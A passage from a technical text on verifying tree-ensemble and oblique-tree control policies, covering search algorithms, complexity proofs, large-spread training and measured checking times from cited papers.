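The tool Veritas builds each combination by choosing a leaf from tree 1, then an overlapping leaf from tree 2, and so on. For each partial combination, it adds the outputs chosen so far to the worst output that each remaining tree can still produce. It always extends the partial combination with the worst estimate. No combination can have a worse output than that estimate, so the estimate is a valid bound throughout the search.

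For the pole, the search starts with the bound of -2.5. If tree 1 outputs -2, tree 2 can only output +2, so the total is -2 + 2 + 0.5 = +0.5. If tree 1 outputs +1, the lowest possible total is 1 - 1 + 0.5 = +0.5. The bound is positive after one step, so the search can stop and report no violation.

Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. The search then reaches complete combinations sooner, although they may not be the worst ones. Each complete combination yields a real state, and if the policy takes the forbidden action there, it fails the check and the search can stop. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas finds exact answers more often than earlier methods and is orders of magnitude faster. Veritas can also compare two ensembles by maximizing the difference between their outputs, which would be useful after pruning a policy.

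### Measured times

In early work on image recognition, Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6, using 784 pixels as inputs. For 100 test images, they looked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, which is harder than a one-step check. The commercial solver Gurobi did this for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees of depth up to 22.

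The tree ensembles were as accurate as the other nonlinear models and more accurate than the linear ones, but tiny changes to an image were enough to make them misclassify it. They were the least robust models under every measure of distance. The comparison may overstate the neural network's robustness, because the solver found the smallest changes for the trees, while the heuristic attack on the network may have missed smaller ones. Still, high accuracy doesn't imply that an ensemble will pass a robustness check.

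In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared their multi-level method with the integer program. The table shows average times per example for boosted ensembles they had trained to resist small changes. The last column compares the safe distance the multi-level method could prove with the exact distance.

| Dataset | Inputs | Trees | Depth | Integer program | Multi-level method | Proven share of exact distance |
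|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.034 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 97% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 8 | 2.5 seconds | 0.58 seconds | 89% |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 59 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 75% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | 8 | about 10 minutes | 12.6 seconds | 96% |

These times come from 2019 solvers and computers, but two patterns are useful. Finding an exact answer took a fraction of a second for the diabetes model, which has 8 inputs and 20 trees and is the closest to a small control policy. The multi-level method was far faster on the large models, but it gave only a lower bound on the safe distance, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

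Ensembles of the same size can differ widely in how hard they are to check. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on altered images to make it more robust, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. Chen and colleagues used a different method to train an ensemble with the same number and depth of trees on the same two digits, and the integer program took 92 seconds per image. The experiments used different solver setups and computers, and sometimes different measures of distance, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

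Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how checking time grows with the size of the ensemble. They trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, and checked them by solving the integer program with the open-source solver SCIP on a single processor core. The time grew exponentially, or polynomially with a large exponent, in both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the checks between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

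Gerlach and colleagues then compared eight training methods on six datasets, including credit scoring and fraud detection. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were usually about ten times faster to check than random forests, but the standard boosted models were also less robust. They tuned the number and depth of the trees separately for each method, so some of the difference may come from the size of the ensembles.

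None of these models is a control policy. A policy with four to ten inputs should be easier to check than the image models, which have far more inputs, but an engineer should still time the check on an early version of the ensemble, as with a network.

### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

Someone who wants an ensemble that is easy to check could limit either the size of each tree or the number of trees. The proof with four-leaf trees already shows that small trees aren't enough. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examine both options in a study of how hard it is to explain a model's decision. They consider five questions about a decision:

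- whether fixing certain inputs guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are
- the smallest number of inputs whose change could alter it
- the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it
- the share of settings of the remaining inputs that preserve it
- the Shapley value of an input, which measures how much that input contributed to the output

Testing whether certain inputs guarantee the decision is a one-step check on a box in which those inputs are fixed and the others can take any value. Results about this test therefore apply directly to policies.

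Bassan and colleagues show that all five questions remain hard for ensembles of constant-size trees. If the number of trees is fixed instead, four of the five take polynomial time however large the trees are. The exception is finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, which is NP-hard even for a single tree.

The algorithms take about m^k time for k trees with m leaves each, in line with the n^K bound for cliques. With 3,200 leaves in total, two trees of 1,600 leaves have 2.56 million combinations, four trees of 800 have about 4 × 10¹¹, and a hundred trees of 32 have about 10¹⁵⁰. The exponent probably has to grow with the number of trees, because checking whether fixing some inputs guarantees the decision is W[1]-hard when parameterized by that number.

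Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer, deeper trees. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much this reduces accuracy. The advice matters less for a policy with very few inputs, because the number of grid cells depends on the total number of thresholds, not how they are divided among the trees. Restricting the trees during training is another way to limit the combinations.

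Combining decision trees into an ensemble makes them harder to analyse. A single tree equivalent to the ensemble can need a leaf for every reachable combination of leaves from the original trees. An ensemble of neural networks is itself a network only slightly larger than its members combined, so verifying it is in the same complexity class as verifying one network.

Linear models become hard to check in even smaller ensembles than trees do. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions are hard for an ensemble of two linear models when the inputs are 0 or 1. This restriction matters for a one-step check, because if the inputs can take any value in a box, finding a state where both models give the forbidden answer is a linear program.

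### How much of the region violates

The boxes of different leaf combinations don't overlap, so the share of violating states can be computed from their volumes, as with the leaf boxes of a single tree. If the constant in the pole example were -1 instead of +0.5, the totals would be -1, +2 and -1 on three equal parts of Q, and the policy would violate the requirement on exactly two thirds of Q.

Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, as it is for networks. In the 3SAT construction with one tree per clause, every satisfying assignment fills 1/2^d of the unit box, so multiplying the share by 2^d gives the number of satisfying assignments.

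In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), Zhao, Toda and Kitamura compute such a share for a more complicated property, which is that an input keeps its classification when a protected attribute, such as race, changes and the other attributes vary slightly. They only count inputs on which the model is confident. Because the property compares two inputs, their tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to search for pairs of boxes that contain a counterexample. The user can stop it at any time and get a lower and an upper bound on the share. Zhao and colleagues also adapted a method from earlier tools for neural networks, but it gave only a lower bound and scaled poorly.

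A control engineer could apply the same idea to an unreliable sensor by treating its reading as the protected attribute. The result would be the share of states in which the policy's action doesn't depend on that sensor.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) present XCount, a tool that counts grid cells instead of measuring volume. It counts those where changing only the chosen inputs can shift the output by more than a given margin. XCount splits the count into smaller problems, solves them with decision diagrams, and combines the overlapping results into an estimate with a guaranteed error and confidence level. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and report that it was about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools.

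Naik and colleagues point out that counting violations is much harder than finding one, in practice as well as in theory. Programs that search for one solution to a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count solutions are far more limited. A cell count can also mislead if the cells differ greatly in size, because a tiny cell counts as much as one that covers half of the state space. A model has many tiny cells where its thresholds are close together.

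## Training tree ensembles that are quick to check

An ensemble is hard to check because a state that reaches the worst leaf of one tree may be unable to reach the worst leaf of another. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) avoid this conflict by restricting training to a class they define, large-spread ensembles, for which a program can check each tree separately and combine the results. The guarantee covers small perturbations around a given state, which limits its use for policies.

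### The large-spread condition

The condition depends on ε, the size of the perturbation that the check allows:

The spread of an ensemble is the smallest distance between two thresholds on the same input in different trees. The ensemble is large-spread for perturbations of size ε if its spread is greater than 2ε.

Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart. The paper measures the distance between thresholds with the same ℓp norm as the perturbation, so when p is at least 1, the distance is their absolute difference.

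The two boosted trees for the pole split at θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.5. If the angle sensor can be off by ε = 0.15, an error can lower θ from 0.52 to 0.38, crossing both thresholds at once. At θ = 0.45, an error can cross either threshold but not both, because they lie in opposite directions. In that case, adding the two trees' worst outputs gives the false alarm of -2.5 from the previous section.

Moving the second tree's threshold to 0.75 makes the spread 0.35, which is more than 2ε = 0.3. The first tree can change its output only if θ starts between 0.25 and 0.55, and the second only if θ starts between 0.6 and 0.9. These ranges don't overlap. At θ = 0.45, the first tree can drop to -2 but the second stays at +2, so the lowest total is +0.5, and an allowed perturbation reaches it.

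With several inputs, a perturbation may still change the outputs of several trees, but it has to change different inputs for each. This is because each input has thresholds from only one tree in any box with sides of at most 2ε. One state in the box can therefore reach the worst leaf available in every tree.

### The checking algorithm

Calzavara and colleagues use forests in which each of m trees casts one vote, with m odd to avoid ties. For two actions, the check works as follows:

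1. Go through each tree once and record the smallest perturbation that leads to a leaf with the forbidden action, ignoring any larger than ε.
2. Count the trees that have such a leaf. If they are a minority, answer "no violation".
3. Otherwise, sort the recorded sizes and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. There is a violation exactly when the combined size is at most ε.

Choosing the smallest perturbations is optimal because every tree has one vote, and combining them is simple because they affect different inputs. Suppose three trees need changes of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09, and ε is 0.06. Flipping the first two trees' votes is enough for a majority. The combined change is 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm (the larger of the two), 0.05 in ℓ2 (straight-line distance) and 0.07 in ℓ1 (their sum). The forbidden action can therefore win under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits but not under the ℓ1 limit.

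The total time is O(N + m log m), where N is the number of nodes in the ensemble. Going through the trees takes O(N) time, and sorting takes O(m log m). Under the ℓ∞ limit, the third step is unnecessary, because the maximum of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε.

### How to train a large-spread forest

It is hard to get a large-spread ensemble by training a large ordinary forest and keeping only trees that satisfy the condition together. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. The approach also failed in practice because every pair of trees in their ordinary forests violated the condition. The trees tended to reuse the same important inputs with the same thresholds.

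Their training tool therefore also moves thresholds. It trains two to six times as many trees as needed and starts with a random one. It then repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest inputs. When two thresholds are too close, the tool lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount. This can create new conflicts, so the tool repeats the process for up to 100 or 500 rounds and discards the tree if conflicts remain. For large forests, it can also divide the inputs into groups and train a separate forest on each, which rules out conflicts between groups.

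Training 75 trees took at most 145 seconds. Training 101 trees of depth 6 with the largest perturbations took 137 seconds on handwritten digits and about half an hour on web spam.

### Accuracy and checking time

Calzavara and colleagues compared their forests with ordinary ones of the same size on four two-class datasets. The table shows the results for forests of 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest perturbation tested on each dataset. "Robust" means that the forest classifies a test example correctly and no perturbation within ε changes the answer.

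| Dataset | Inputs | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and dresses | 784 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA, malware | 630 | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 254 | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

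The ranges reflect examples that the general verifier couldn't decide within a second. The accuracy loss was negligible on the digits but large on malware and web spam. For forests of 25 trees of depth 4, the loss was at most two percentage points on every dataset.

Training fewer ordinary trees may be a simpler alternative to large-spread training. On web spam, an ordinary forest of 25 trees was more accurate than the large-spread forest of 101 trees (90% against 85%) but less robust (78% against 82%). Gerlach and colleagues found that, once a forest has enough trees, adding more generally has little or no effect on its robustness.

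The gain in checking time is clearer. Calzavara and colleagues checked their large-spread digit forest with their own tool, CARVE, and an ordinary forest of the same size with SILVA, a general verifier. Both tools ran on the full test set, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory per example.

| Tool | Total time | Peak memory | Examples without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA | 14,448 seconds | 64 GB | 190 |
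| CARVE | 129 seconds | 0.03 GB | 0 |

Even with ten minutes per example, SILVA left 166 examples unsolved.

### Boosted ensembles

A boosted ensemble adds up its trees' scores instead of counting their votes, so some trees matter more than others. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount may have to choose between a small change with a small effect on the score and a larger change with a large effect. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the large-spread method to boosted ensembles.

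Under the ℓ∞ limit, there is no such choice, because changing one input doesn't use up the allowance of another. The program finds the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up their scores, which takes O(N) time in total. This is the quick bound from the previous section, and it is exact for a large-spread ensemble.

When the inputs share a perturbation budget, the problem is NP-hard. The proof for ℓ1 uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of positive integers adds up to a target G. Each of the m integers has its own input and a stump that adds the integer to the score when the input exceeds that integer. All inputs start at 1/(m + 1), their changes may total at most G, and the policy takes the forbidden action if the score reaches G.

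With the integers 3, 5 and 6, the inputs start at ¼. For G = 8, raising two inputs just past 3 and 5 changes them by slightly more than 7.5 in total and gives a score of 8, which is a violation. For G = 7, the same change exceeds the limit, and raising the third input past 6 gives a score of only 6, so there is no violation. In general, the starting values reduce the required change by less than 1 in total, so the integers chosen in a violation must add up to at least G and less than G + 1, which means they add up to exactly G.

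These stumps share no inputs, so the ensemble is large-spread for every ε. The Knapsack construction by Wang and colleagues is also large-spread for every ε, so it already proves hardness for large-spread ensembles under every ℓp norm with 0 < p < ∞. Their proof is the safer reference for p > 1, because the 2024 preprint of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* raises the integers in its thresholds to the power p, where the argument needs their pth roots.

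A dynamic program, similar to the budget-step method for stumps in the previous section, still solves many of these problems quickly. It processes whole trees instead of single inputs, and for each tree it either changes nothing or uses part of the budget to reach one of the leaves. The running time is proportional to the number of budget steps, so it is only pseudo-polynomial, meaning it grows with the size of the numbers and not just with how many digits they have. For example, an ℓ1 budget of 0.15 has 150 steps at three decimal places and 1,500 at four.

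To train these ensembles, the researchers modified LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees, so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold on the same input that would violate the condition. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the resulting models were as accurate as ordinary boosted ones on Fashion-MNIST (97%), MNIST (99%) and Webspam (99%). Under the other limits, they lost at most three percentage points. On Webspam at ε = 0.0006, boosted large-spread ensembles with 101 trees reached 97% accuracy, compared with 85% for the voting forests.

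The checking times for 500 test examples varied more. At the largest ℓ∞ perturbation on Fashion-MNIST, SILVA took 3,448 seconds to check an ordinary ensemble, while the new tool, CARVE-GBM, took 4 seconds to check the large-spread ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, SILVA took between 1 and 4 seconds and CARVE-GBM between 3 and 13, so the restriction did not save time there. The comparison leaves out Veritas, the faster general search described in the previous section, so it may overstate the advantage.

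### When only a few inputs may change

The ℓ0 norm counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much each one changes, so it can model failed sensors. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, includes this norm in its NP-hardness theorem. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who solve the ℓ0 case for stumps in O(T + d log d) time, where T is the number of stumps and d the number of inputs.

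The 2024 preprint's hardness claim appears to be wrong. Its proof gives each integer s a tree that tests s separate inputs, so a 20-digit integer would need about 10²⁰ inputs. Subset Sum is hard only when the integers are that large, so the reduction does not take polynomial time. The paper's own dynamic program also solves the ℓ0 case in polynomial time. It takes at most about N × d steps, because the budget is a number of inputs and never needs to exceed d.

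Stumps are simpler still because reaching a different leaf never requires changing more than one input, so the program can pick the largest drops. In deeper trees, reaching one leaf may require changing one input and reaching another may require changing three, so dynamic programming is necessary.

In the ℓ0 case, the drawback is instead that no two trees may test the same input if even one input is allowed to change. A policy with four inputs could have at most four trees. This is because the ℓ0 distance between two different thresholds is 1, so the spread can't exceed 2 if two trees share an input.

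### What this gives for a policy

Neither paper applies the method to a reinforcement learning policy. Their experiments use classifiers and check perturbations around individual test examples.

A controller could use the same check at each time step to test whether any sensor error within ε could change the action it is about to take. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, and visiting them all would take about 1.3 milliseconds at ten million nodes per second. The check would detect a fragile decision as it arises, but it would not show before deployment that the policy is safe throughout a region.

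Checking a large region requires dividing it into boxes with sides of at most 2ε. For the pole's region Q and ε = 0.01, this gives 15 × 20 = 300 boxes. Six inputs with 20 pieces each would give 64 million boxes, which would take about 23 hours to check at the same speed. Ten inputs would take about 400 years.

No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case unless P = NP, because large-spread ensembles can still encode 3SAT over a large box. The encoding in the previous section has one tree per clause and puts every threshold at ½. The thresholds can be spread out by having clause j of k use ½ + j/(2k + 2) for a plain variable and ½ - j/(2k + 2) for a negated one. An input above ½ then makes every negated literal of that variable false, and an input of ½ or less makes every plain one false. No input value can then satisfy one clause through a plain literal and another through its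 negation, so the ensemble has a violation in the unit box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With three clauses, the spread is ⅛, so the ensemble is large-spread for any ε below 1/16.

An engineer can instead apply the idea to one particular region. If each input has thresholds from only one tree inside the region, adding up each tree's worst leaf there gives the exact worst case, however large the region is. Checking an existing ensemble for this condition only requires listing the thresholds inside the region. But the condition is restrictive, because it allows at most d trees to vary within the region.

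The standard condition also allows fewer trees when there are few inputs. If an input ranges from -1 to 1 and ε is 0.1, at most ten trees can test it. Four such inputs therefore allow at most 20 trees that use two inputs each. The image, malware and web spam datasets have hundreds of inputs, so they barely test this limit. The closest evidence comes from two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 inputs, on which the boosted large-spread ensembles lost at most two percentage points of accuracy.

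The polynomial-time guarantee for boosted ensembles also covers only two actions. Calzavara and colleagues note that a problem with more classes can be split into several two-class problems, but a policy that picks the highest score takes the forbidden action only if it outscores all the others at the same state. The three-action Knapsack example in the previous section uses only one stump per input, so it is large-spread for every ε, but checking it on a box is still NP-complete.

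## Trees whose splits combine several inputs

The single oblique split θ + ω ≤ 0 matches the pole's diagonal boundary exactly, but its leaves are no longer boxes. With continuous inputs, a program can still check one oblique tree in polynomial time. Oblique trees are harder to handle than axis-aligned trees when the inputs are yes/no, when exact volumes must be computed, or when several trees vote.

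### One linear program per leaf

Each split on the path to a leaf contributes one linear inequality, so the states that reach the leaf form a polytope. The one-step check works as follows:

1. For each leaf with the forbidden action, collect the inequalities on the path from the root.
2. Add the inequalities of the region.
3. Solve a linear program that searches for a state satisfying all of them.
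4. If it finds one, return that state as the violation. If no leaf gives one, answer "no violation".

The right branch of a split requires the weighted sum to be strictly greater than the threshold t, which a linear program can't express directly. The usual remedy is to add a variable δ that is at most 1, require the sum to be at least t + δ on each right branch, and maximize δ. The leaf overlaps the region exactly when the maximum is above zero.

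In the running example, one leaf pushes left, and its only inequality is θ + ω ≤ 0. The minimum of θ + ω over Q is 0.1, so the tree passes. Adding θ ≥ 0.3 and ω ≥ -0.2 proves this, because the sum, θ + ω ≥ 0.1, contradicts θ + ω ≤ 0. Every linear program without a solution has a proof like this, with a multiplier for each inequality. A "no violation" answer for an oblique tree therefore has a short certificate, with one list of multipliers per forbidden leaf.

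A program can check a single split by testing one corner of a box, but it has to consider two splits together. Suppose a leaf requires θ + ω ≤ 0.3 and θ - ω ≤ 0.2. Each inequality holds for some states in Q, since both left-hand sides can be as low as 0.1. But adding the inequalities gives 2θ ≤ 0.5, so θ is at most 0.25, which is too low for any state in Q. For axis-aligned leaves, the program can check each input separately without missing such a conflict.

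### What each leaf costs

Comparing a leaf's box with the region takes 2d comparisons for d inputs, however deep the leaf is. The linear program for an oblique leaf at depth D has d variables and D + 2d inequalities when the region is a box. If, as before, a machine processes ten million tree nodes or solves 1,000 linear programs per second, checking a full tree of depth 10 takes 0.2 milliseconds if it is axis-aligned and about one second if it is oblique. At depth 20, the times are 0.2 seconds and 17 minutes.

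As with boxes, the program can skip branches that miss the region. At each split it already has a state from the current piece, which lies in one of the two children, so it only needs to solve a linear program to check whether the other child meets the region.

A polytope region adds almost nothing to the cost, because its inequalities simply join the others. For a single split, the robustness radius has a formula:

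> radius = |w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d - t| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

At (0.7, 0.1), the ideal rule gives 0.8/2 = 0.4.

Rounding needs more care here than with boxes. Linear programming solvers usually accept a solution that breaks an inequality by a tiny amount, often around one part in a million. A result that depends on such a small margin doesn't prove that a violation exists or that none does, so an engineer should confirm violations by running the policy and recheck the multipliers in exact arithmetic.

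### Yes/no inputs make a depth-2 tree hard

Some inputs can only be 0 or 1, such as a signal that a robot's foot touches the ground. A linear program may then return a state that can't occur. Consider this tree on three yes/no inputs:

> If 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ > 7, take the permitted action.  
> Otherwise, if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≤ 6, take the permitted action.  
> Otherwise, take the forbidden action.

The sum is always a whole number, so an input reaches the forbidden leaf only if its sum is 7. No selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so the tree has no violation. The linear program still returns x = (1, 0.8, 0), whose sum is 7. If the two thresholds were 8 and 7, the state (1, 1, 0) would be a real violation.

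The same construction works for any list of positive integers and any target G, with thresholds G and G - 1. The tree has a violation exactly when some of the integers add up to G, which is the Subset Sum problem. The one-step check on yes/no inputs is therefore NP-complete for oblique trees with two splits and three leaves. With one split the check is easy, because the program can set each input separately to whichever value lowers the sum. Bassan and colleagues also use Subset Sum to prove that two linear models are enough to make an ensemble hard to analyse.

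Subset Sum is hard only when the integers have many digits, so this particular tree is easy to check if its weights have few digits. Deeper trees can be hard to check even with small weights. A 3SAT clause such as (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) is true exactly when x₃ - x₁ - x₂ ≥ -1, which is an oblique split with weights of -1 and 1. A tree can test one clause per split, go to a permitted leaf as soon as a clause is false, and reach the forbidden leaf if all k clauses are true. This tree has only k + 1 leaves, and checking it solves 3SAT. Setting every input to ½ satisfies all the inequalities, so the linear program has a solution even when the formula is unsatisfiable. The same fractional state broke the first network proof.

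A policy with b yes/no inputs needs at most 2^b linear programs per leaf, one for each combination of their values. Lunar Lander, a common simulated test task, has six continuous inputs and two yes/no signals for leg contact, so it needs at most four linear programs per leaf. With dozens of yes/no inputs, a mixed-integer solver is the better choice.

Restricting the splits avoids this problem. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) train oblique trees in which each split either weighs several continuous inputs or tests one yes/no input. Each yes/no test on a path then fixes one input, and the splits on continuous inputs define a polytope. One linear program per leaf is again enough, provided that the region being verified has no inequalities that combine yes/no inputs.

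### The exact share of violating states

The violating share of a region is the total volume of its violating parts divided by the region's volume. These parts are boxes in an axis-aligned tree, but can be other polytopes in an oblique tree. With two inputs, their areas are easy to compute. For example, if Q extends down to ω = -0.4, the ideal rule pushes left in a triangle with two sides of length 0.1. The triangle's area is 0.005 and the region's is 0.18, so the violating share is 1/36, or about 2.8%.

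With d inputs, even a single split is hard to measure exactly. Take the part of the unit box where a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d ≤ t, with positive integer weights. Its volume is

> 1/(d! a₁ … a_d) × Σ ±(t - c)^d,

where the sum runs over the corners of the box whose weighted sum c is at most t. The sign is plus if the corner has an even number of ones and minus if it has an odd number. There are 2^d corners, so the formula can have exponentially many terms.

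No polynomial-time shortcut exists unless one exists for counting the solutions of Subset Sum, which is #P-complete:

1. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, the volume is a polynomial in t of degree d, so measuring it at d + 1 values of t determines the polynomial.
2. When t passes a whole number T, every corner with c = T adds a term. The leading coefficient, multiplied by d! a₁ … a_d, therefore changes by the number of such corners with an even number of ones minus the number with an odd number.
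3. To stop these from cancelling, add a number M to every weight, where M is larger than the sum of the original weights. A corner with k ones then has a sum of kM plus its original sum, so all corners with the sum kM + G have exactly k ones and the same sign.
4. Repeating this for each k from 1 to d counts all the selections that add up to G.

Computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard. This hardness matters less for control policies, because the exact volume can be computed in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. Randomized methods can also estimate the volume to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time.

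### Votes of several oblique trees

The clique method fails once leaves can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, and one oblique split is enough for that. Suppose three stumps vote on the pole:

| Stump | Votes "left" if |
|---|---|
| 1 | θ ≤ 0 |
| 2 | ω ≤ 0 |
| 3 | θ + ω > 0.5 |

With θ on the horizontal axis and ω on the vertical axis, the first half-plane lies to the left of the vertical axis, the second lies below the horizontal axis, and the third lies above the line θ + ω = 0.5. The first and second both contain (-0.5, -0.5), the first and third both contain (-0.2, 0.9), and the second and third both contain (0.9, -0.2). No state lies in all three, because θ ≤ 0 and ω ≤ 0 imply θ + ω ≤ 0. The clique method would still report three votes for "left", although the true maximum is two.

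The test works if it checks larger groups of leaves. By Helly's theorem, convex sets in d dimensions all share a point if every d + 1 of them do. The pole has two inputs, so checking every three leaves is enough, while a policy with six inputs requires groups of seven. Alternatively, a search can add one tree at a time and solve a linear program for each partial combination of leaves. With K trees of n leaves each, this takes polynomial time if K is fixed, but the number of combinations can reach n^K.

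Stumps also lose their special status, because an oblique stump ties several inputs together. The following vote encodes a 3SAT formula with d variables and k clauses on the unit box:

- For each variable, one stump votes for the forbidden action if x ≤ 0.2, and another does so if x ≥ 0.8.
- For each clause, one stump votes for the forbidden action if the clause's literals add up to at least 0.7, where "not X" has the value 1 - x.

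The two stumps of a variable never both vote for the forbidden action, so that action gets at most d + k votes. It gets that many only if every input is close to 0 or 1. Three false literals then add up to at most 0.6, while a single true literal adds at least 0.8, so every clause must be true. With k - 1 more stumps that always vote for the permitted action, d + k votes are a bare majority.

The three-clause formula from the network proof needs 11 stumps, and an action needs six votes to win. The forbidden action gets six votes at (1, 0, 0), five at (1, 1, 0) and three at (½, ½, ½). It also wins throughout a small box around each satisfying assignment, so the hardness doesn't depend on exact arithmetic.

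This vote is also a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. For such threshold networks, the check is in NP because a certificate can list each unit's output, and a linear program can then find the state. With a fixed number of inputs d, the check takes polynomial time, as it does for one layer of ReLU units, because K stumps divide the state space into a number of regions that grows at most like K^d.

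### Unfolding a network into an oblique tree

A ReLU network can also be rewritten as a single oblique tree. Each first-layer unit switches on or off where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, so it acts as an oblique split. Once a branch has fixed which first-layer units are active, every weighted sum in the second layer is a linear function of the inputs, so the second-layer units become oblique splits too. Repeating this through the last layer gives a tree with up to one branch per activation pattern.

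Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, build this tree from the root downwards with three rules:

1. If some unit can be on for some states at the current node and off for others, split on that unit, starting with the earliest layer.
2. If no unit can switch but different actions can still win, split on the difference between two actions' scores.
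3. If only one action can win, make a leaf with that action.

Linear programs check whether each side of a proposed split contains any states. If one side is empty, the ReLU unit is always active or always inactive for the states that reach the split, so the tree doesn't branch on it, which keeps the tree smaller.

In one example, a network with a single hidden unit gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). The corresponding tree splits at x₁ ≤ 0 and then at x₁ ≤ 0.001, which gives three leaves. The second action never has the highest score. The two-unit network for the pole becomes a tree with one split, θ + ω ≤ 0, the same as the ideal rule's. The tree needs no split on the second unit because that unit is off whenever the first is on, and the policy always pushes left when the first is off.

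Chang and colleagues prove that the number of leaves is at most the product of the hidden layers' region counts, times 2^(A-1) for A actions. The table applies this limit to three network shapes from their experiments.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Leaves if every unit splits | Upper limit without empty branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 8 | 512 | 326 |
| CartPole | 4 | 8 + 8 | 131,072 | 53,138 |
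| MountainCar | 2 | 32 + 32 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1,119,364 |

CartPole is the full version of the pole task, with the cart's position and speed as extra inputs. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers in less than 60 seconds, so the largest trees were probably well below these limits. The trees grew faster with network size for CartPole than for MountainCar, which they attribute to CartPole's larger number of inputs. The limit on tree size is polynomial in layer width only if the numbers of inputs, layers and actions are fixed. The exponent grows with the number of inputs times the number of layers, as it does when a verifier lists a network's linear regions.

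Converting a ReLU network to a tree doesn't avoid the hard part of verification, because building the tree requires solving much the same linear programs as listing the network's linear regions. For a single question about a small input region, a branch-and-bound verifier does less work because it only needs to consider the units that can switch there. The tree is worth building if an engineer will ask many questions about the same policy.

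Questions about many time steps are of this kind, because the solver needs a copy of the policy for every step. Chang and colleagues used their own solver, which combines logical search with convex optimization, to check whether the policy would bring the car to the hilltop within T steps from every starting point in an interval. The check took more than 60,000 seconds once T exceeded 38 for the network with one hidden unit, and once T exceeded 64 for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On CartPole, neither form finished in time beyond ten steps.

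A second method computes a box around the reachable states every few steps and continues from that box. With this method, the tree made verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers. These speedups are for a general solver. Chang and colleagues leave a comparison with state-of-the-art verifiers to future work, so their results don't show whether conversion beats a tool such as α,β-CROWN.

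Chang and colleagues suggest deploying the network as the controller and using the equivalent tree only for verification, because the tree took longer to choose an action as the network got deeper.

### Writing an oblique tree as a network

The reverse translation, from tree to network, is much more efficient, and it has made oblique trees easier to train. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) turns a tree with k splits into a network with 2k ReLU units. If z is the weighted sum at a split minus its threshold, the network has the units max(0, z) and max(0, -z), and only one of them can be positive. Each leaf's score is the sum of all the units except those that are positive when a state turns off the path to that leaf. The leaf that the state reaches has the highest score because its sum leaves out no positive units.

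For the pole's single split, this gives max(0, θ + ω) for "right" and max(0, -θ - ω) for "left", which is the two-unit network in the running example.

Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network, which converts back into a tree without loss. It is better to verify the tree than the network. With continuous inputs, a tree with 32 leaves needs at most 32 linear programs, while the equivalent network has 62 ReLU units, and a verifier that doesn't use the tree's structure might branch on many of them.

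Panda and colleagues ignore states that lie exactly on a split because such states have zero probability, but a proof has to cover them. At such a state, two leaves can have the same score in the network, so the cautious approach is to count the state as reaching both sides of the split.

### What oblique trees gain on control tasks

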